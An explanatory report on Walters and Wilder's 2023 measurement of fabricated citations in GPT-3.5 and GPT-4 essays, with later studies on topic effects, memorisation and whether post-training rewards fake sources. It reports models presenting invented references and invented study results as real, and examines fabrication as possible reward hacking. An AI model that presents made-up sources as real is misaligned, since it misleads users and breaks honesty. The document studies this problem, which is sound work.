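# Walters and Wilder's 2023 study of fabricated citations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

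## How Walters and Wilder tested ChatGPT's citations

ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, can write an essay with a bibliography, but some of the works it cites may not exist. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, measured how often this happens. They had two versions of the chatbot, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each write 42 short literature reviews, then searched for all 636 works in the 84 bibliographies. GPT-3.5 cited 222 works, of which 121 (55%) did not exist. GPT-4 cited 414, of which 74 (18%) did not exist. William H. Walters was a librarian at Manhattan College in New York. Esther Isabelle Wilder is a sociologist at Lehman College and the CUNY Graduate Center whose interests include trends in scholarly publishing, according to AAAS's *Esther Wilder, Ph.D*.

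Walters and Wilder use "citation" to mean an entry in the list of works at the end of a paper, not a mention of a source in the running text. They call a citation fabricated if the work it cites does not exist and real if the work exists, even if some of the details are wrong. A substantive error is a wrong author, title, date, journal, volume, issue, page number or publisher in a real citation. The fabrication rate is the number of fabricated citations divided by the total number of citations a model gave. Substantive errors do not affect this rate, so a rate of 18% does not mean that the other 82% of citations are correct.

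### The two models in April 2023

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are language models, programs that continue a text. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a model processes a very large amount of text during training and gradually gets better at predicting the most likely next word. Training changes a large set of numbers, the model's parameters. OpenAI says the finished model keeps no copies of the texts, and the company's *Approach to data and AI* describes its models as "learning machines, not databases".

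Next-word prediction is enough to produce a reference because references are so regular. After an essay on e-cigarettes and the heading "References", the likely next item is a surname, then an initial, a year in brackets, a title with words like "vaping" and "adolescents", the name of a health journal and a few numbers. A model trained on many bibliographies can supply each piece without consulting a catalogue, and next-word prediction by itself doesn't check whether the finished entry belongs to an actual article. Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli noted in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations*, in May 2023, that ChatGPT's training data ran to 2021 and that it had no direct access to the internet. The test did not involve web search, which lets a model look up pages while it answers.

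ChatGPT's output also varies by chance. Several next words are usually plausible, and OpenAI warns that the same question may get different answers at different times. Walters and Wilder had each model write one paper per topic, so a second run would have produced different bibliographies and somewhat different rates.

GPT-3.5 was free to use, while GPT-4 required a subscription, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) had priced at $20 a month in February. Subscribers got GPT-4 on 14 March, as Capelouto reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'* (2023), and Walters and Wilder tested it about three weeks later. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI said the new model scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's internal tests of factual accuracy, which were not about bibliographies. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4 still "hallucinates"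 facts, meaning that it presents false statements as true. In August 2023 GPT-3.5 was still free and GPT-4 still required a subscription, and Walters and Wilder could not know what share of users had GPT-4.

### Six earlier counts

Walters and Wilder list six earlier studies that counted fabricated citations, five of them medical. Wagner and Ertl-Wagner asked ChatGPT 88 radiology questions, and Hueber and Kleyer tested it on rheumatology. Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to fake it*, also asked medical questions. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had it write 30 short papers for a general audience, and Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, had it draft 50 research proposals. The sixth study, in geography, is by Terence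 Day, a professor. Fox News' *Catching ChatGPT cheaters* quotes his advice to check references by looking them up on the internet.

| Study | Field | Citations | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Geography | 18 | 94% |
| Gravel and colleagues | Medicine | 59 | 69% |
| Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | Radiology | 343 | 64% |
| Hueber and Kleyer | Rheumatology | 19 | 58% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Medicine | 115 | 47% |
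| Athaluri and colleagues | Medicine | 178 | 17% |
| All six | | 732 | 51% |

The 51% average is not very meaningful. Nearly half of the citations behind it come from the one radiology study, and without the study by Athaluri and colleagues, the remaining five average about 62%. That study's rate may be low partly because ChatGPT itself proposed the 50 research topics, and partly because the five people who checked the references accepted one as genuine if any part of the article turned up in a search. The checkers failed to find 28 of 178 references, or 16%. The 17% in the table is for journal articles alone, and Walters and Wilder add that the figure may be as high as 23% if book chapters and websites are included.

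Some later papers wrongly treat Walters and Wilder's study as the first on the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, credit them with "the first systematic study", and Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, writes that the empirical study of the problem "began with" them. But Gravel and colleagues posted their results on 24 March 2023, before Walters and Wilder ran their test, and by 11 April Athaluri and colleagues had already described their own study as the first of its kind.

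None of the six earlier studies properly compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Hueber and Kleyer's study, which covered 19 citations, is the only one that may have used GPT-4, and Walters and Wilder put a question mark beside its version number. Walters and Wilder gave both models the same topics in the same words, and most of those topics were outside medicine.

### The topics and the prompt

The 42 topics are typical of first-year composition courses at American universities. They include the original purpose of Stonehenge, the effects of Brexit on the British economy, the historical origins of the idea of purgatory, and the pros and cons of molten salt reactors for nuclear power. Most call for a broad overview like those on Wikipedia, and none is a specialised scientific subject. This suits a study concerned with student essays, but it means the two rates describe how the models did on fairly well-covered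 subjects.

Walters and Wilder began every prompt with the same text, following a pattern recommended in a guide to chatbot prompting. They told ChatGPT to "act as an academic researcher" and to write a paper of about 2,000 words, with citations in brackets and a bibliography of at least five scholarly sources, such as journal articles and scholarly books. The topic followed, phrased as a question. They opened a new chat for each topic so that nothing could carry over from one paper to the next.

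ChatGPT's replies had a length limit, so the first reply never contained a complete paper. Walters and Wilder then typed "Please continue", more than once if necessary, and ChatGPT resumed where it had stopped. If the paper was nearly finished when they did this, ChatGPT sometimes added more text after the bibliography, occasionally with more references. Walters and Wilder discarded everything after the first bibliography, which left one list of works per paper. They generated all the texts in the first week of April 2023.

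Neither model fully followed the prompt. The GPT-3.5 papers averaged 834 words and the GPT-4 papers 1,003, and none of the 84 reached 1,400. Twelve of the 42 GPT-3.5 papers cited fewer than the minimum of five works, while every GPT-4 paper met it. GPT-3.5 papers cited an average of 5.3 works and GPT-4 papers 9.9. GPT-4 therefore supplied about two thirds of the 636 citations, so a single rate for both models combined would mostly reflect GPT-4.

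Every work cited in the bibliographies was at least broadly relevant to its paper's topic, and 93% were scholarly. One GPT-3.5 paper included a note that its bibliography entries were samples and did not represent actual sources. Five of the supposed literature reviews were written as empirical studies, with invented methods and results.

### Deciding whether a work exists

Walters and Wilder recorded each citation's full bibliographic details and classified its source as an article, book, book chapter or website. They used "website" only for web content that fit none of the other three types. To find the cited works, they searched Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, the library catalogue WorldCat, the Directory of Open Access Journals, the medical database PubMed, the scholarly database Scopus, and the websites of journals and publishers. These included every search method mentioned in the previous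 studies of ChatGPT's citations.

Walters and Wilder counted a citation as real if they found a work that matched or nearly matched it in both title and authors. Near matches included citations with small errors, such as giving one author the initials of the next author on the list. If the title and authors led to a real article but the journal name was wrong, they counted the citation as real but with a substantive error. Before classifying a work as fabricated, they browsed the journal issue in which it should have appeared and searched the publisher's site.

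To see how the rule sorts citations, suppose that Ann Marlow and Peter Dunn published an article called "Harbour tolls and the price of grain" in 2009, in volume 12, issue 3 of the *Journal of Coastal History*. The people, article and journal are invented.

| Citation in the bibliography (all invented) | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow, A., & Dunn, P. (2009). Harbour tolls and the price of grain. *Journal of Coastal History*, 12(3), 201–219. | The article, with every detail as given | Real, no substantive error |
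| Marlow, A., & Dunn, P. (2009). Harbour tolls and the price of grain. *Journal of Coastal History*, 21(3), 201–219. | The same article, but in volume 12 | Real, with a substantive error |
| Marlow, A., & Dunn, P. (2011). Port taxes and bread riots in northern towns. *Journal of Coastal History*, 14(2), 88–107. | Two real historians and a real journal, but no such article | Fabricated |

The third citation shows why the last step was to look through the journal itself. Its authors exist and write about roughly this subject, and the journal would plausibly publish such an article. If a search finds nothing, the databases might just have a gap. But when the contents page of volume 14, issue 2 lists other articles on the cited pages, a database gap can't explain the failed search.

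A single ChatGPT answer can include both fabricated references and real ones with errors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reproduce an answer with two fabricated references and a third that has the right authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume, page numbers and PubMed number. Under Walters and Wilder's rule, the third would count as real.

Walters and Wilder set no numerical threshold for a near-match, so they relied on judgement. They also give no figure for how often two people coding the same citation separately would agree. Athaluri and colleagues reported almost perfect agreement among their five checkers, though on a simpler question. Walters and Wilder published the topics, all 84 texts and their coding of each citation, so anyone who doubts a verdict can look up the cited work again.

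*HALLMARK* (2026), a collection of test cases for citation-checking software, includes 341 of the journal-article citations from that file. In 139 of them, the article does not exist. *HALLMARK* also counts a citation to a real article as a hallucination if the title, authors or journal are wrong, which adds another 30, for a total of 169. Walters and Wilder coded those 30 as real citations with substantive errors, so their fabrication rates of 55% and 18% are based on the more lenient standard.

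## Fabrication rates by source type, and the size of the fall

GPT-3.5 invented articles much more often than books. GPT-4 invented far fewer of both, but most of the book chapters it cited still did not exist. Walters and Wilder give a fabrication rate for each source type:

| Source type | GPT-3.5 citations | GPT-3.5 fabrication rate | GPT-4 citations | GPT-4 fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
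| Articles | 128 | 73% | 255 | 18% |
| Books | 78 | 23% | 126 | 8% |
| Chapters | 10 | 70% | 23 | 70% |
| Websites | 6 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| All | 222 | 55% | 414 | 18% |

The paper reports percentages, which can be converted back into counts. By this conversion, GPT-3.5's 121 fabricated citations were 93 articles, 18 books, 7 chapters and 3 websites, and GPT-4's 74 were 47 articles, 10 books, 16 chapters and 1 website. The total of 140 fabricated articles is one more than the 139 in *HALLMARK*, so the conversion is about right.

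Taken together, books, chapters and websites were fabricated no more often than articles. GPT-3.5 fabricated 28 of its 94 citations to these sources (30%), compared with 73% of its article citations. GPT-4 fabricated 27 of 159 (17%), compared with 18% for articles.

GPT-4 fabricated 17% of the books, websites and chapters it cited. The rate was 70% for chapters (16 of 23) and 8% for books and websites (11 of 136). Chapters made up 6% of all GPT-4's citations but 22% of its fabricated ones.

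### How far to trust the chapter figures

The samples of chapters are small, with 23 for GPT-4 and 10 for GPT-3.5. A 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea of which underlying rates are compatible with a count. The usual formula for it is unreliable on small samples, and the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact binomial calculation, which suits small counts better, puts GPT-4's fabrication rate for chapters between 47% and 87% and GPT-3.5's between 35% and 93%. These ranges are somewhat too narrow if several of the chapters came from the same few papers.

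GPT-4 very probably did worse on chapters than on articles, since even 47% is far above 18%. It is unclear whether GPT-4 did better on chapters than GPT-3.5, because the identical figures of 70% are compatible with a large improvement, no change or a decline. The website figures are even weaker evidence, since one fabricated website out of ten is compatible with any rate from almost zero to 45%.

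GPT-3.5 also invented the book in four of its seven fabricated chapter citations (57%), and GPT-4 did so in three of 16 (19%). With so few cases, the drop means little. GPT-4's other 13 fabricated chapter citations named real books, so a reader who looked up only the book in a library catalogue would find it and might wrongly conclude that the chapter was real.

A real journal or publisher name doesn't show that a citation is real. For both models, only 2% of the fabricated articles named an invented journal, and no fabricated book named an invented publisher. Formatting doesn't distinguish real citations from fabricated ones either. Every citation followed American Psychological Association style, and small errors, mostly wrongly capitalised titles, were equally common in both groups. GPT-3.5 supplied web links more often for fabricated works (18%) than for real ones (5%).

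### Did GPT-4 just cite safer sources?

Books made up a smaller share of GPT-4's citations than of GPT-3.5's (30% versus 35%), and articles a larger share (62% versus 58%). GPT-3.5 fabricated book citations much less often than article citations, so this shift does not explain GPT-4's lower overall fabrication rate.

To see how much the mix matters, take GPT-3.5's 222 citations and apply GPT-4's fabrication rates to them:

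| Source type | GPT-3.5's citations | GPT-4's fabrication rate | Expected fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 128 | 18.4% | 23.6 |
| Books | 78 | 7.9% | 6.2 |
| Chapters | 10 | 69.6% | 7.0 |
| Websites | 6 | 10.0% | 0.6 |
| All | 222 | | 37.3 |

Applying GPT-4's fabrication rates to GPT-3.5's mix of source types gives 17% of 222 citations, almost the same as GPT-4's actual 18%. Applying GPT-3.5's rates to GPT-4's mix gives 57% instead of 55%. The change in mix therefore explains none of the fall and, if anything, slightly raised GPT-4's fabrication rate.

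Fabricated articles made up 42% of all citations from GPT-3.5 and 11% of all citations from GPT-4. This difference accounts for about five sixths of the fall in the overall fabrication rate, and books account for most of the rest.

### The rate fell more than the number per paper

The fabrication rate fell by two thirds, from 55% of citations for GPT-3.5 to 18% for GPT-4. The number of fabricated citations in an average paper fell by only about 39%, from 2.9 to 1.8, because GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works per paper.

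The fabrication rate is more useful for judging whether a single reference is likely to exist, while the count of fabricated citations matters more to someone who has to clean up the whole bibliography. The count also depends on the prompt, which set a minimum of five works and no maximum. If both models had given exactly five works at their observed fabrication rates, the average paper would have had 2.7 fabricated citations with GPT-3.5 and 0.9 with GPT-4.

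The rate of fabricated references can fall while their number rises. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares older and newer models on mathematics without internet access. From the older to the newer of two large Qwen models, the share of fake references fell from 22% to 15%, but the number per answer rose because the newer model cited so much more. In Walters and Wilder's study, both the rate and the number fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

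### Errors in the real citations

Walters and Wilder found at least one substantive error in 43% of GPT-3.5's 101 real citations and 24% of GPT-4's 340.

| Substantive error | Real citations it could affect | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, issue or page numbers | Articles and chapters | 34% | 13% |
| Date | All | 22% | 16% |
| Author names | All | 14% | 6% |
| Journal title | Articles | 14% | 4% |
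| Publisher or organisation | Books, chapters and websites | 9% | 3% |
| Title of the work | All | 6% | 3% |
| At least one of these | All | 43% | 24% |

These errors vary a lot in seriousness. A wrong journal title can send a reader to the wrong place, but a wrong year often does little harm, and most of the errors in titles and author names were minor. Dates improved least between the two models. ChatGPT often gave the year an older work went online instead of the year it was first published. Walters and Wilder point out that Google Scholar has had similar trouble with dates.

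Combining the two tables shows that the share of citations that were both real and free of substantive errors rose from about 26% with GPT-3.5 to about 62% with GPT-4. This is probably the most useful number in the study for a student who wants to paste a reference into an essay without correcting it. By this measure, GPT-4 looks much better than GPT-3.5 but still quite bad.

The same calculation per paper looks less flattering:

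| Average per paper, calculated from the published tables | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Real citations with a substantive error | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Real citations without a substantive error | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| All citations | 5.3 | 9.9 |

Papers written by GPT-3.5 averaged 3.9 citations that were fabricated or wrong in some detail, and papers written by GPT-4 averaged almost as many, 3.7. The GPT-4 papers each had about one fewer fabricated citation, about one more that was real but inaccurate, and many more good ones. This is still progress, because an inaccurate citation can be corrected, while a fabricated one has to be removed.

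GPT-4's remaining errors may also be harder to catch. *HALLMARK* ran citation-checking tools on the study's article citations, using its own broader definition of a hallucination. Its tool, bibtex-updater, caught 99% of the hallucinated citations from GPT-3.5 and 84% of those from GPT-4. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no database to consult, caught 94% and 58%. *HALLMARK* attributes the lower rates for GPT-4 to its subtler errors, mostly real papers cited with the wrong authors. A tool that searches by title finds such a paper and may accept the citation without checking who wrote it.

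### Could the fall be chance?

Walters and Wilder give no confidence intervals, but their totals are enough for a rough calculation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for comparing language models. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent citations is fabricated, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard errors are 3.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 1.9 for GPT-4. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 37-point gap, from about 29 to 44 points.

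That interval is too narrow, because citations in the same paper are not independent. A model may get most of its references right in a paper on Stonehenge and most of them wrong in one on molten salt reactors, if its training data included much more about Stonehenge. Ten citations from one paper would then carry less information than ten from ten different papers. Miller found that allowing for such clustering can more than triple the standard error.

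The published tables don't show how strongly the fabricated citations clustered. They do allow a worst case, in which every bibliography is either entirely fabricated or entirely real. Each paper then counts as a single observation, and $n$ drops from 222 and 414 to 42 for each model:

| Assumption | Standard error, GPT-3.5 | Standard error, GPT-4 | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citations independent | 3.3 points | 1.9 points | 29 to 44 points |
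| Each paper counts once | 7.7 points | 5.9 points | 18 to 56 points |

Allowing for differences in bibliography length as well widens the second interval slightly, to between 17 and 57 points, which is still well above zero. The worst case is also far more extreme than is likely, since it would mean that about 23 GPT-3.5 bibliographies and seven or eight GPT-4 ones were wholly fabricated. The calculation also doesn't account for both models writing on the same 42 topics. If the same topics were hard for both, comparing the models topic by topic would narrow the interval, as Miller explains.

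The published tables firmly establish that GPT-4's citations were less often fabricated than GPT-3.5's, but not that each GPT-4 paper contained fewer fabrications. The number of fabricated citations per paper fell from 2.9 to 1.8. If citations are independent, the interval for that fall is roughly 0.5 to 1.7, but in the worst case it runs from a rise of 0.4 to a fall of 2.6.

Clustering also matters to users. If GPT-4's fabricated citations were scattered at random, only about one in seven of its ten-item bibliographies would contain none. Many more would contain none if the fabrications were concentrated in a few papers, but the remaining bibliographies would have fabrication rates well above the average.

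### One run, one prompt, one week

Having only one paper per topic matters less with 42 separate papers per model, because lucky and unlucky runs on different topics tend to cancel out, and the intervals already include this kind of chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, warns that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, but this is mainly a concern when the gap is small. Repeated runs would have made the estimates more precise and shown whether a model struggled with the same topics each time.

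The use of a single prompt is a more serious limit, and the confidence intervals don't account for it. Asking for three references on a narrow question, or telling the model to leave out anything doubtful, might have produced quite different rates and a different gap between the models. The whole test also ran in a single week, and the results might have differed at another time. The intervals apply only to other broad essay questions like these 42, not to specialised research topics.

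### No rates by topic

The paper reports no fabrication rates by topic, so readers can't tell from it whether the purgatory essay had more fabricated citations than the Brexit essay, or whether a few essays with many fabrications raised the average. They could calculate this from the study's data file, Supplementary Appendix 3. *HALLMARK* sorts the article citations into humanities, social sciences and natural sciences to compare how well checking tools perform, but gives no fabrication rates for these groups.

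Even with the file, rates for single topics would be very rough, because the GPT-3.5 bibliographies had only two to eleven entries each. In a paper with five citations, one more fabricated reference raises the rate by 20 points, so a difference between two topics could easily be chance. Grouping the topics into broad fields would give steadier rates, but the groups would still differ in many ways besides subject, such as how many books and articles the models cited.

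## Differences by topic, and why models invent references

Walters and Wilder chose broad, familiar topics, so the rates they found may not hold for specialised subjects. Some later researchers who deliberately varied the topic found large differences, but their evidence on the cause is mixed.

### Six reviews of mental disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, adapted the 2023 prompt for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. In June 2025 they asked it for literature reviews of about 2,000 words with at least 20 citations. The reviews covered major depression, which has a huge literature; binge eating disorder, which has a smaller one; and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance), which is the least studied of the three. For each condition, they used one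 prompt for a general overview and another for a specialised review of digital treatments. They used the 2023 study's test for whether a citation was real.

| Condition | General review, fabricated | Specialised review, fabricated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |
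| All | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 20% |

The overall rate of 20% depends heavily on the choice of conditions. A study of depression alone would have reported 6%. GPT-4's 18% in 2023 is likewise an average over the topics Walters and Wilder chose.

The comparison between general and specialised prompts is much less clear. The overall gap, 17% against 24%, could easily be chance (P = .21). The specialised prompt did far worse on binge eating disorder, but the general prompt did somewhat worse on body dysmorphic disorder. This fits poorly with the idea that a thin literature leads to fabrication. Linardon and colleagues count more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder, so body dysmorphic disorder should have had the highest fabrication rate of the three.

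They ran each prompt only once, so each condition's rate comes from only two bibliographies. They also treated the 176 citations as independent in their significance tests, which makes the difference between conditions (P = .001) look more certain than it is. A cruder test is to count each review as one observation. Both depression reviews had lower rates than any of the other four, which would happen about one time in 15 if the condition made no difference. This suggests that the condition matters, but six reviews are too few to establish it.

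GPT-4o also gave DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles, for 33 of the 35 fabricated citations. Of those DOIs, 21 worked but led to unrelated articles. A working link is therefore poor evidence that a citation is real unless someone checks that it opens the cited article.

### Comparisons between fields

Naser ran a much larger test, published in March 2026. Ten models listed papers on 25 or 26 topics in each of four fields, producing 69,557 citations. A program looked these up in three scholarly databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and year. Naser counted any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated. By that measure, the hallucination rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

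Naser attributes this order to training data. AI researchers post much of their work freely online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. That is plausible, but some of the pattern could come from how the citations were checked. About 58% of the "hallucinated" citations scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had an AI model with web search check 75 citations from that range, it found 71 of the works. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the hallucination rate for all fields combined from 42% to 17%. Naser doesn't give the looser rates by field, so part of the gap between AI and structural engineering could reflect how well the databases cover each field. Some prompts also supplied a list of real papers to choose from, so the rates reflect both recall from training and copying from the prompt.

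An older study found almost no difference between fields. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write introductions on ten topics in summer 2023. They could not find 15 of the 55 works it cited in the natural sciences (27%) or 11 of the 47 in the humanities (23%). With so few citations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 13 points lower in the natural sciences to 21 points higher, even assuming the citations are independent. They also excluded niche topics, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

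GPT-3.5's overall rate in that study was 25%, less than half the rate Walters and Wilder found for the same model a few months earlier. Prompt and method may therefore matter more than field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports published fabrication rates from 18% to 95%, and warns that researchers use such different prompts and definitions that their results are hard to compare. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence about topics because the method stays fixed.

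### Does ChatGPT treat citations as special text?

Walters and Wilder suggest that ChatGPT may recognise citations and copy them exactly, and that it may fabricate them when it fails to recognise which parts of a text are bibliographic data. They argue that if it only predicted likely words, all its citations should be fabricated or wrong, but many are right.

The premise that a model must treat references specially to copy them exactly is doubtful. If a reference appears thousands of times in the training data in nearly the same form, predicting the most likely next word is enough to reproduce it exactly. The explanation also fits the other results poorly. References about binge eating disorder are as recognisable as references about depression, so a failure to recognise citations doesn't explain why the rates differ. And if ChatGPT had mistaken the fabricated citations for ordinary prose,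 their formatting should have been worse than that of the real ones, but it wasn't.

### Common works and rare ones

A more promising explanation is that models recall works that appeared often in their training data and guess at the rest. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example of such a guess. When asked for papers on a marketing technique, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent article that combined some authors from one real paper, the start of a title from another and the name of a real journal.

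Niimi then had GPT-4.1 suggest 100 papers on 20 computer-science topics. Seventeen did not exist, 68 existed but had errors, and 15 were entirely correct. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with citation count (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the count), and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers.

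This shows that fame improves accuracy, but it doesn't directly show that obscurity causes fabrication, because a nonexistent paper has no citation count. Niimi also found lower scores in the less-cited half of all 100 references, but that comparison is partly circular, since the published averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 nonexistent papers fell in that half.

Evidence from repeated questions avoids this problem. When Naser gave a model the same prompt three times, 89% of the citations that appeared at least twice matched a real work, compared with 29% of those that appeared only once. *GhostCite* (2026) also reports that real citations recur more reliably than fabricated ones, and that the most frequent are famous papers. We would expect this pattern if real citations come from memory and fabricated ones are guessed anew each time.

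Kalai and Vempala (2023) also give a mathematical argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for why rare facts should lead models to hallucinate. It concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of such facts, and 200 of them concern facts mentioned only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, about 20% of further mentions would concern facts missing from the set.

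A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match how often things really occur. Such a model must therefore spend about 20% of its output on facts it has never seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and plausible false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. Leaving out two terms that are tiny for large training sets, the result is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \gtrsim \frac{\text{facts that appear exactly once}}{\text{all mentions of facts}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

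*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that later simulations support the predicted link. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examines the link by deliberately making a model less calibrated, so that it favoured facts it had learned well, and reports that the model then hallucinated less.

Kalai and Vempala conclude that fabricated references are not mathematically inevitable. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so references rarely occur only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala's bound therefore gives no reason for a model to invent titles, and they suggest other causes, such as limited capacity. A model has to store many other things besides article titles in its parameters, and it may retain little of a reference that appeared five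 or ten times in the training data.

In this weaker form, the explanation fits most of the evidence, including the low rate for depression. It also predicts little contrast in Mugaanyi and colleagues' study, which left out niche topics. It could also explain GPT-4's trouble with book chapters in 2023. Library catalogues and bookshops list books far more often than individual chapters, and 13 of GPT-4's 16 fabricated chapters were in real books. The result for digital treatments of body dysmorphic disorder still doesn't fit, though it comes from one bibliography of 17 works.

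### Does training reward fake sources?

Scarce training data can explain why a model has no real reference to give, but not why it makes one up. Walters and Wilder briefly suggest a reason at the end of their paper. Developers train chatbots on human feedback. People tend to prefer confident answers, and a fabricated citation looks as good to them as a real one unless they check it.

Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, after registering his predictions. He compared three families of openly available models, each at four stages of training. The first stage is the base model, which has only learned to predict text. In the later stages, known as post-training, developers train the model to imitate example answers and then to give preferred or correct ones. Each of the 12 versions answered 900 questions on US case law, academic research and medicine.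 A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure ones, and a third had no correct reference.

Every version answered each question under four prompts: the question alone, and the question with a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, or a request for a long answer that didn't mention sources. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained even one fabricated citation, and counted answers without citations as clean. His percentages therefore aren't comparable with Walters and Wilder's 55% and 18%.

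| Prompt | Base models, answers with a fabricated citation | Post-trained models, answers with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 9% | 34% |
| Request for at least two citations | 1% | 74% |

Asking for citations more than doubled the rate in post-trained models. Asking for a long answer raised it only to 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Base models had low rates because they seldom cited anything. One of them gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final version. Not all base models had low rates, however. Naboulsi later added three more versions, including the base model Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for citations.

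His main prediction about training failed. He reasoned that if rewards drive fabrication, post-training should raise it most on obscure works, where a real answer exists but the model is unlikely to recall it. Fabrication on those questions rose from 5% in base models to 57% at the final stage, but it rose about as steeply on well-known works. With 12 versions, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected. Adding three versions raised that chance to 83%, and the result was again null, with a slight difference in the opposite direction. He decided to add them after seeing the first null result, but set the rules before collecting the new answers.

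The timing is also evidence against rewards being the main cause. Most of the rise had happened by the end of the imitation stage, when the model learns to copy example answers and receives no reward for its own. Those examples could still teach a model that good answers have sources.

Naboulsi acknowledges a simpler explanation, that post-trained models follow instructions. A model that has to supply two citations and can't look anything up will sometimes invent them. He also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, and it scored the final version's answers higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. With the number of citations held equal, that fell to 52%, close to an even split. A poorly designed reward could therefore give higher scores to answers with more citations, but he didn't examine or change the rewards that developers used.

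These effect sizes are rough. Naboulsi relied on an AI judge with web search, and when he checked a sample by hand, 12 of its 60 "fabricated" verdicts were wrong. Asking for citations widened the gap between post-trained and base models by 48 points in his corrected analysis and by 34 in his registered analysis. The results may not apply to ChatGPT, because the main study covered no closed models, and in an exploratory pilot on one, asking for a long answer raised fabrication more than asking for citations did.

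GPT-4 always met the minimum of five works and GPT-3.5 often fell short, yet GPT-4 fabricated a much smaller share, so instruction-following alone can't explain the 2023 results either. Most likely, two of the explanations apply together: post-training makes a model supply references on request, and how well it learned the relevant literature determines how many of them are real.

If so, allowing a model to leave references out should help, and to some extent it does. Across Naboulsi's 12 versions, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% for the question alone to 32% when the prompt included a statement that uncertainty was better than guessing. But Naser's recall prompts also included an instruction to cite only papers the models were confident existed, and the models still produced many references that had no match in the databases.

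## Whether newer models fabricate less

GPT-4 also fabricated a smaller share of its references than GPT-3.5 in at least four other tests, though the size of the drop varied widely. Models released since then have not improved steadily. Their fabrication rates depend on the task, whether they can look references up, and how often they decline to give one.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on other tasks

Chen and Chen (2023) found the largest fall in fabrication, from 98.1% of the articles GPT-3.5 cited to 20.6% of those GPT-4 cited, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *AI Hallucinations with Citations*. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) prompted both models on every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification and describe the improvement as slight.

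In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) asked the models for trials that met the criteria of 11 published reviews of shoulder tendon problems. In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) asked for 20 influential articles on each of 25 psychology topics.

| Study | What the models had to cite | GPT-3.5, fabricated | GPT-4, fabricated |
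|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Sources for essays on 42 broad topics | 55% | 18% |
| Chen and Chen | Journal articles | 98% | 21% |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Economics papers | over 30% | over 20% |
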